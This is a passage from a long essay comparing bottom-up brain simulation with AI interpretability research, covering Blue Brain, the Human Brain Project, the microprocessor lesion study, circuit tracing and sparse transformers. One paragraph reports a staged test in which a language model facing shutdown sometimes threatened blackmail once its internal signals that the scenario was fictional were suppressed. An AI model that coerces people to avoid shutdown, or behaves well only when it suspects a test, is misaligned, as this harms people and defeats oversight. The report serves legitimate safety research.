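Degeneracy also makes it harder to identify a mechanism from behaviour. A modeller who adjusts a simulated circuit until it produces a normal pyloric rhythm has found one of at least 452,516 solutions, and the lobster may use another. Perturbations can help to tell them apart. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study that adapted the 2004 model, started with 100 circuits that had different parameters but similar output, then changed the parameters to see how much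 each circuit could tolerate. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. If two model circuits behave alike under normal conditions but fail at different points, an experimenter can learn which is the better model by perturbing the real circuit until it fails.

### A reconstruction of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, simulated a much larger circuit. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated piece of the cortex of a two-week-old rat, from the area that receives signals from the hind limb. The piece was about 0.3 cubic millimetres in volume and contained about 31,000 neurons.

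The team had recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 were clear enough to classify by shape, and the team made digital copies of 1,009. They also tested the electrical responses of more than 3,900 neurons, measured the thickness of the cortical layers and counted cells. Combining shape with electrical behaviour gave 207 types of neuron.

The team had to infer much of the rest. Slicing brain tissue cuts off neurons' branches, so a program repaired them, then made extra neurons by slightly changing the branches' angles and lengths. Where the team had no suitable example of a rare type of neuron, they used one from a neighbouring layer.

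They also had no connectome for this tissue, so they inferred the wiring from rules:

1. They placed the digital neurons in the simulated volume and found every point where one neuron's axon passed close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. There were about 638 million such points.
2. They removed some of these points at random.
3. They removed connections that had too few contact points, because connected cortical neurons usually share several synapses.
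4. They removed more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the chance that two neurons were connected agreed with measurements.

This left about 37 million synapses, one in 17 of the original points, which formed about 8 million connections between pairs of neurons. Markram and colleagues report that the result matched the number and location of synapses for every type of connection that experimenters had studied. They also compared the simulated tissue with real tissue stained for seven markers of inhibitory cells. The number of marked cells at each depth agreed moderately well (r = 0.65), and the team called the reconstruction a first draft.

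The simulation produced activity that nobody had programmed directly. The neurons fired together in waves or more independently, depending on conditions such as the level of calcium around them, and the transition between the two was sharp. Markram and colleagues say the model reproduced a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals without having its parameters tuned to fit them. This is an achievement for a model with so many parts. But given the lobster simulations, realistic activity is fairly weak evidence that the parts are right, because other combinations might have produced it too.

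Markram and colleagues say that the different states support "diverse information processing strategies". They did not show the tissue carrying out a task, such as distinguishing between touches on the leg. The model therefore explained little about what the 207 types of neuron are for. A researcher could delete one type and see how the firing changed, but would not know whether the change mattered to the rat.

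### The Human Brain Project

In October 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram as one of its leaders. According to its original proposal, the project aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". In July 2014 several hundred scientists criticised the project's management and scientific approach in an open letter to the European Commission.

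Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent set out some of the scientific objections that year in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* They complained that the project was becoming an expensive exercise in managing databases and developing computers, while its leaders were cutting back cognitive neuroscience. The cutback was a serious loss for a simulation project, because cognitive neuroscientists study the abilities a simulated brain should have.

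In *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models* (2014), Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued more generally that large models could be useful, but only if researchers tied them closely to behaviour and could vary how much detail they included. They were wary of choosing one supposedly correct level of detail and expecting interesting behaviour to emerge. Eliasmith's group had already built Spaun, a model that used 2.5 million much simpler neurons to perform eight tasks, including remembering lists of digits and writing them down with a simulated arm.

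The lobster study supports this criticism. Prinz and colleagues could reject almost 98% of their circuits because they knew what a working circuit does. Someone simulating cortex can check that the firing looks normal, but a circuit might fire normally and still be useless to the animal.

### What the modellers can say in reply

Markram and colleagues put their data, reconstruction and results on a public website, so other researchers could use them even if they disagreed with the project's aims. Combining measurements from separate laboratories in one model also exposed inconsistencies that could otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Published estimates of neuron density in rat cortex ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, and even the highest was too low to account for the number of synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000.

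The reconstruction also makes testable predictions. The team's rules predict 1,941 types of connection between cells of different shapes, including many that nobody had measured, and the number of synapses in each. Researchers can check these numbers under a microscope. If they are right, the rules could save a lot of mapping.

These are good reasons to value the work, but they mostly concern anatomy and shared data, so they don't answer the critics' point about function. A correct prediction of how many synapses join two neurons would support the wiring rules without showing what the connection does. A shared database would be useful even if nobody ever ran the simulation.

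### How the two projects ended

The Human Brain Project changed course after an independent committee reviewed the dispute. The committee recommended fewer, more concrete goals, and told the project to bring in cognitive and systems neuroscience. The leadership changed, and researchers combined the bottom-up work with studies that started from behaviour.

The project ended in 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU. (The official assessment attributes the whole €607 million to the EU.)

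*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission, is very favourable overall. The reviewers credit the project with more than 3,000 publications, a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain data and software. They are more cautious about its original ambition, saying that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour "is still in its early phase" and that large cell-level simulations are beyond the means of most researchers.

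The Virtual Epileptic Patient, one of the project's most promising medical products, uses much less detail. It simulates how seizures spread through an individual's brain, to help surgeons decide where to operate. It models the collective activity of the neurons in each small region rather than simulating each neuron. Results from a clinical trial were not yet available when Pipa and colleagues wrote. If the trial succeeds, it will be because the modellers had a definite problem and chose a level of detail to suit it.

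Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The project planned to leave behind a reference model of the whole mouse brain, along with its data and software. It may well have succeeded by that standard, but a project could meet the standard without explaining anything a mouse does.

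### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

Computers are no longer the main obstacle to simulations of this kind. In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and other institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. The program divided each neuron into many compartments to calculate voltages along its branches. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds.

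That is roughly 290 times as many neurons as in the rat reconstruction. But the simulation was mainly a test of whether a computer could run such a model, and its synapses could not change through learning. Nobody has measured all the connections of a mouse's cortex, so the builders filled in most of them from partial data and general patterns, as Markram's team had done. The simulation will become more useful as an explanation when researchers replace those guesses with measurements or show that they don't matter.

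One of its builders, Anton Arkhipov, also helped to write the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which describes how much data is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time, cell by cell. The gap is much wider in mammals:

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
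| Worm | About 50% | About ten complete maps |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Whole brains imaged, with checking under way |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands | Complete maps of adult brains and nerve cords |
| Mouse | About 1 million, or roughly 1% | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked |

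Mapping the connections between neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain, with roughly 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain, with 86 billion, would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost at present would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and more than 2,000 exabytes for a person, although compression could reduce this greatly.

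Running a simple model would need comparatively little hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a mouse brain made of simplified neurons would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest current AI chips could hold. A single chip could do the arithmetic fast enough, but moving data between chips would slow the simulation down.

The shortage of recordings will be harder to fix than the shortage of maps. Researchers can spend years imaging a preserved brain, but a living one moves, scatters light and gets damaged. Zanichelli and colleagues, like Haspel and colleagues, therefore want to use small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules.

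They also say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. This is a better argument for very detailed models than the hope that understanding will emerge from them. Researchers can build a detailed model of a small animal and remove one feature at a time to find out which features its behaviour depends on. Pugliese and colleagues did something similar when they reduced the fly's simulated nerve cord to a walking circuit of three neurons.

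### Models with only the necessary detail

Other researchers start with a phenomenon and model only the biology they think it requires. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Xiao-Jing Wang (2026) describes several such models, many from his own group. One simulates how a monkey detects a very faint image.

In the experiment, some trials showed an image so faint that the monkey noticed it only some of the time. On trials without an image, the monkey occasionally gave a false alarm by reporting one. Neurons in the primary visual cortex fired according to whether an image was there, while neurons in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired according to whether the monkey reported one. The prefrontal neurons were therefore also active during false alarms.

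The model represents the cortex as a set of areas, with connection strengths based on anatomical measurements in monkeys. Its "connectome" is therefore much coarser than a map of individual synapses. The model reproduced the activity in both areas, and its chance of detecting an image rose with contrast much as the monkeys' did.

The model also predicted that prefrontal activity jumps suddenly on each false-alarm trial, at a different moment each time, although it seems to climb gradually when experimenters average many trials. Suppose activity jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second, and the jump is equally likely to come at any point within one second. Halfway through that second, half the trials have jumped, so the average is 30. Over the full second, the average rises smoothly from 10 to 50.

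Researchers can test this by recording many prefrontal neurons at once and looking at individual trials. Halfway through a trial, activity should be near either 10 or 50 if Wang is right, and near 30 if it really climbs gradually. The result would also matter for drift-diffusion models, which explain decisions as a gradual build-up of evidence. The test requires no knowledge of ion channels, and a far more detailed simulation would not have made the prediction clearer.

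A second model needs more detail because it addresses what particular types of neuron do. People and animals can sort cards by colour, then switch to sorting by shape when the rule changes without warning. Wang and a colleague suspected that certain inhibitory neurons help by blocking whichever feature is irrelevant. They built a network with three types of inhibitory neuron and trained it on a version of the task. One module learned to track the rule, and another learned to make the choice. When they silenced the inhibitory type that acts on dendrites, the network's performance fell to chance, and its activity patterns under the two rules became much more alike.

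This shows only that such neurons could do the job, but experimenters can test whether they do it in an animal by silencing the same type of cell in a mouse. The model combines both strategies, since the researchers chose the cell types from biology and let training set the connections. Wang wants to train networks built on maps of the whole cortex to do many tasks. The first attempt, which he calls a "baby step", performs a short-term memory task.

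The weakness of this approach is that researchers must decide in advance what to leave out. A worm model without peptides can fit the data and still get a mechanism wrong. Eliasmith and Trujillo's advice to vary the amount of detail is a sensible safeguard. If adding a feature changes none of the predictions researchers care about, they can leave it out with more confidence; otherwise, the changed predictions are worth testing in an experiment.

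## Does the wish for interpretable AI favour building from known parts?

AI developers have a practical reason to want explanations. A company can test a language model on a million prompts, but the tests don't show how it will respond to the other prompts customers type. If engineers knew how the model reached its answers, they could work out where it was likely to fail, repair the faulty step without disturbing the rest, and have some reason to trust it in untested situations. Engineers can do much of this with bridges and microchips, which they assemble from parts they understand. The comparison seems to favour building AI the same way, instead of training a network first and explaining it afterwards.

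A trained network already consists of parts that people understand, and its owners can read every weight. Nobody understands a living neuron nearly as well. But people lack an account of what a trained network's billions of parts do together. They have such an account of a microchip because engineers planned its layout.

### Three routes to a system people can read

The most direct way to make an AI interpretable is to design it by hand, as programmers did with the chess program that beat Kasparov. Someone who reads such a program can say what each piece is for. Hand-written software still has bugs, but a programmer can usually trace them to their source. However, as Sutton described, systems full of human design tend to lose to trained ones on hard tasks. For example, nobody has hand-written a program that converses as well as a language model.

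Developers can also train a network first and then reverse engineer it into features and circuits that people can follow, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This leaves the network's abilities intact, but the network may not contain parts that a person would recognise.

Training under constraints falls between building from known parts and training opaque models. Developers let the network learn but limit what it can learn so that the result stays interpretable, for instance by allowing each unit only a few connections. These limits usually make the network somewhat less capable.

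A brain simulated from its neurons up doesn't fit neatly into any of these routes. Its builders would know the parts, but nobody designed the arrangement, so the builders would have to reverse engineer the simulation much as they would a trained network. They could first test their tools on a system that people already understand.

### Neuroscience tested on a microprocessor

Several years before Konrad Körding and Boyden argued for whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience, Körding and Jonas studied a microprocessor as if it were an animal. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run early video games. Jonas and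 Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the animal's "behaviours", and ran each for ten simulated seconds without player input.

They knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. It then repeats the cycle. They wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like that description.

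They first lesioned the chip, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and another 200 stopped two of them. A further 186 stopped just one game, and the remainder, a little under half, made no difference. The transistors that stopped just one game perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to need while it was starting up, so a different set of games would have produced a different list. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of its parts were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

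For the tuning analysis, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex are tuned to edges at a particular angle. None of the five shown in the paper directly controls a pixel's brightness. The correlation probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture differed between stages of the game.

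They analysed connectivity in two ways. In one, a program grouped the transistors around three registers into types according to their wiring. Some of the types meant something, such as one made up of transistors that hold a stored value. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the types gave little idea of how the processor works. The other analysis used Granger causality, which asks whether the past of region X helps to predict region Y. It compares two models:

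Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + b₁X(t−1) + b₂X(t−2) + … + error

If the second model predicts Y clearly better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. When applied to average activity in five regions of the chip, the method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps its running result. But it also wrongly showed communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The method measures prediction, and one signal can help predict another without affecting it.

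Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. One tracked the processor's clock and another the switch between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but someone who knew only that it has a clock and sometimes writes to memory would not know how it computes.

The experiment tests fairly directly whether known parts are enough. The researchers had a complete wiring diagram and knew exactly how each transistor responds to its inputs. Their simulation would have perfectly predicted new data and the effects of perturbations. They still could not use it to produce the page or two of explanation found in a textbook.

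Better methods might still have explained the processor. Jonas and Kording blame the methods for the failure and suggest three improvements. Experimenters could isolate one operation, for example by making the processor repeat a single sum while they disabled transistors. They could start with better hypotheses, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. And they could develop methods of analysis that search for modules within modules, or that compare several chips. The advice about hypotheses is in slight tension with Kording's later case against hypothesis-led research. The test also put neuroscience at a disadvantage in one respect, because the games were only starting up and nobody varied the input. Research on the fly's feeding and motion circuits, which had both controlled stimuli and a good idea of what each circuit was for, has gone much better.

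### From neurons to features

Researchers who study artificial networks have the same unlimited access that Jonas and Kording had. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues used it to examine a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that networks are made of features, each of which detects something recognisable, and that the weights join features into circuits. One unit detects cars, and the weights leading into it show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. This is better evidence than a tuning curve, which would show what the unit responds to but not how it produces that response.

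Many other units responded to a mix of things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. If so, units are often the wrong parts to study, just as individual transistors are the wrong parts for explaining an adder.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the AI company Anthropic tries to find better parts. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers that process the information at each word. The researchers train a second network to imitate the processing layers. It has far more units than the original, up to 30 million for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but training discourages it from using many at once:

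loss = Σ(imitated output − true output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on the network's activity. About a hundred features are typically active at each word, and many correspond to something a person can name.

For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activity by the strength of the path between them. In one example, the model had to finish "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly added "DAG". The resulting graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and from there to a feature for writing "DAG". To check such graphs, the researchers change a feature's activity in the original model and see whether later features respond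 as the graph implies. The results mostly matched the graphs.

It is hard to say what share of the model's behaviour this explains. For a small 18-layer model, the best imitation chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong and those that were very easy for it. Even when the two networks choose the same word, they may work differently. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the imitation missed as unexplained "error" terms, which guarantees that the output matches exactly. They then prune the graph, which by default removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

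Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts of the tools. The original graphs show what information attention moved between words, but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. They compare AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also arose without anyone programming them.

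### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper tool that explains less of the machinery. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, either now or later. At each word of a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, h, which each layer reads and updates. For each layer l, the researchers calculate:

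J(l) = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)]

The fraction measures how much a small change in layer l's numbers at position t changes the final layer's numbers at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying layer l's numbers by J(l), and then applying the model's own last step for turning numbers into words, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out patterns that generally make the model more likely to say a word, whatever the context.

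In one test, researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. These experiments avoid the mistake made with the chip's tuning curves, because the researchers changed the patterns and observed the effect on the model's answers.

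The word patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's overall activity. When the researchers split the representation of a concept into a part made of these patterns and a remainder, the patterns typically accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Variance measures the size of a signal, and a small signal can have a large effect, so the 10% figure is not the share of the model's behaviour that the lens explains.

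Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the strongest word patterns, the model still wrote fluently, judged the sentiment of sentences and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of which thoughts people can consciously access. The researchers use it to describe what the patterns do, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

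An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why developers want such tools. In a staged scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and related words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on signs that the scenario was a test, which nobody could have learned from its replies alone.

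The lens can only produce single words or pieces of words, so it may miss an idea with no short name. It shows that "spider" and "legs" are both present, but not how the model relates them. Some of the lists it produces make no sense to the researchers.

### Why a convincing circuit can be wrong

Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest set of units that reproduces some behaviour of a network. A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰, too many to check. In *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this problem are intractable, meaning that, on standard assumptions, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

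This result is about the worst case, so it is less discouraging than it sounds. Trained networks may have regularities that make their circuits easier to find, and Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions that a program can answer efficiently. The practical lesson, as with Gurushankar and Grover's proof, is that researchers should not expect one procedure to work on every system. They may also have to accept circuits that are good enough without knowing whether a smaller one exists.

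Finding a circuit that works doesn't settle how to explain a network either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such small networks on simple logical functions that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Even a single unit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit is high only when both its inputs are high. If "high" means "true", the unit computes AND. If "high" means "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes OR. The voltages or activations are the same in both cases, and nothing in the unit determines which reading is correct. The rest of the network might rule one out, but Méloux and colleagues found that several whole algorithms could also pass the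 field's causal tests. This goes further than the degeneracy of the lobster's circuits, because here one network has more than one explanation even though every parameter is known.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If all the candidate explanations predict the same behaviour in new situations, a developer who only wants predictions can use any of them. But if she wants to repair the network, she has a problem, because the explanations may locate the fault in different parts of it.

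Another reason it is hard to know where to make a repair is that the layer where a fact seems to be stored may not be the best one to edit. Researchers have used causal tracing to find where language models store facts. They disrupt the model's representation of, say, the Eiffel Tower, so that it can no longer name the city, and then restore the original activity one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer, the fact seems to be stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested this by editing the facts, and found that causal tracing was little help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

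Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that an intervention can even appear to confirm a mechanism the network never uses. In a simplified version of their example, a network has three units, x, y and z, and its output is x + 2z. For one input, x and y are both 1, and for another they are both −1, while z is always 0, so only x carries information to the output. A researcher who suspects that the sum y + z matters runs the first input but changes the sum from 1 to −1, its value for the second input, by lowering y and z by 1 each. That makes z equal to −1, so the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, the same as for the second input. The output changed only because she gave z a value it never takes in normal use, but the result seems to confirm her suspicion.

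Researchers can guard against this by checking whether their interventions produce activity that normally occurs in the network, and by testing the parts of a suspected mechanism separately. In this example, changing y alone would have had no effect.

### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid much of the tangle instead of sorting it out later. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. With so few connections per unit, a concept can't easily spread over many units.

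The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network fixed at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

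The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines which closing mark follows.

A second circuit shows how such an explanation can help safety engineers predict a model's failures. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and it produces two brackets if the average is high enough. This average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model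 would wrongly produce one bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

These were favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, so someone might have found it without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 such connections, and the parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The researchers think that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing what to look for, as an adder would have been hard to find on the chip.

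Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a network of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger networks improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without the models becoming harder to interpret. They say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

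So they also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model along with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark unit and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

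This approach has brought trained language models closer to the engineer's ideal than any other, but it doesn't build them from known parts. Sparse and dense transformers have the same kinds of unit. The sparse ones are easier to interpret because each unit interacts with fewer others.

### Would a copy of a brain be safer?

Neuroscientists have proposed a different kind of help. Patrick Mineault, who was so sceptical of the game-playing flies, co-wrote a roadmap called *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault and colleagues, 2024). It argues that people are an attractive model for safe AI because they are the only agents known to have general intelligence. People also cope well with conditions they have never met before, explore the world safely, understand what others mean, and can cooperate.

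The roadmap covers proposals to copy the brain's architecture and ways of processing information, train AI on brain recordings, build senses and movement by imitating brains and bodies, scale up designs based on theories of cognition, and use neuroscience's methods to interpret AI. Only the last aims directly at making a system easier to understand. Training a network on brain recordings might make it respond more like a person, which could well make it safer, but its weights would be as hard to interpret as before.

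A faithful copy of a brain would have the same problem on a larger scale. If neuroscientists can't explain how a person's 86 billion neurons produce a decision, they won't be able to explain it in a copy just because the copy runs on a computer. The copy would be much easier to experiment on, since researchers could record every simulated neuron, silence any of them, and restart from exactly the same state as often as they liked. But Jonas and Kording could do all this with their chip. They also concluded that the organisation of the computation would be very hard to extract even from a perfect connectome.

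A defender of copying could argue that people trust one another without reading each other's brains because they have long experience of how people behave, and that this experience would apply to a copy that really behaved like a person. This is reasonable, but it supports copying because the copy would be familiar, not because anyone could understand its workings. The copy would also have to be accurate in the respects that matter for trust, and even an accurate copy might lie, since people sometimes do.

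Neuroscience's methods could be useful sooner, partly because an artificial network allows the cleaner experiments that Jonas and Kording asked for. AI could also help neuroscience. Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on artificial systems whose workings are already known, and a sparse transformer would be a good candidate. A neuroscientist could lesion the model that closes quotation marks, measure its tuning curves, and check whether the results identify the 12 nodes.

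### Complete explanations or useful tools?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something like a brain scan for AI and set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He worried that models would become extremely powerful before anyone understood them.

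A month later Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied to hopes of this kind in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They argued that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of work had produced little of practical use. They recommended studying networks from the top down, beginning with how concepts appear in the activity of the whole network, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. Their argument about size resembles Lillicrap and Körding's demand for compression, but Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should give up on complete explanations.

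Some specialists moved partway towards this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had turned away from complete reverse engineering towards methods they could test on practical problems. Earlier that year, they had found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity detected harmful requests better than methods based on learned features did.

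Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious aim that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that developers who understand why a model misbehaves can fix the cause and not just the symptom. For example, a classifier could have flagged some of the model's mistakes with brackets, but only understanding the circuit showed that longer lists would make them worse. Still, his team acknowledges in its paper that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The team suggests using sparse models to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which is close to the pragmatic position.

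The Jacobian lens strengthens the pragmatic case, since it revealed the effect of "fake" and "fictional" on the blackmail test without a full account of the model. Finding nothing unusual with the lens would be much weaker evidence that a model had no harmful plans. The lens's developers say that a harmful habit might become so well practised that it bypasses the word patterns, as ordinary grammar does, and the lens would then miss it.

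## Do designs taken from the brain match trained networks on hard tasks?

Someone who understands intelligence should be able to build an intelligent machine, by an engineer's standard. Ideas from neuroscience and psychology have already improved AI, so the dispute is about how much more engineers should copy. Some think AI needs the basic design of the cortex, or even the wiring of an animal's brain. Others expect large trained networks to keep performing best without either.

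### Two ideas that crossed between fields

Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to an edge at one angle in one place, while complex cells respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Similarly, convolutional networks apply a filter across the image and then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, a step called max pooling. If an edge moves slightly, the filter's response moves with it, but the pooled response stays much the same. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) also traces the idea of stacking such steps in many layers to the visual cortex.

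Convolutional networks borrow little from the brain beyond the arrangement of their units. Engineers train them by backpropagation, which works back from the error at the output to find how much each connection contributed to it. It is unclear how the brain finds each synapse's contribution to an error, because a synapse can respond only to signals that physically reach it.

Dopamine research got a theory from AI, and AI had got the idea from psychology. In conditioning experiments, an animal learns that a signal such as a bell predicts food. These experiments inspired temporal-difference learning, in which a program predicts future reward and calculates an error at each moment:

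δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the program's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number up to 1. The lower γ is, the less distant rewards count. Suppose a bell always comes before juice worth 1, and γ is 1. Before training, V is 0, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, V rises to 1 as soon as the bell rings, so δ is 1 at the bell and 0 at the juice. If the juice does not come, δ is −1 at the time it was due.

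The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired at unexpected juice, later fired at the signal that came before the juice instead, and paused when expected juice did not come. In 1997 he and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons send δ to other parts of the brain as a training signal.

Neither exchange needed a complete list of the brain's parts, so both are better evidence for Zador's compact theories than for copying brains in detail. Researchers did, however, have to record from individual cells to discover complex cells and to recognise δ in a monkey.

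### Monty and the cortical column

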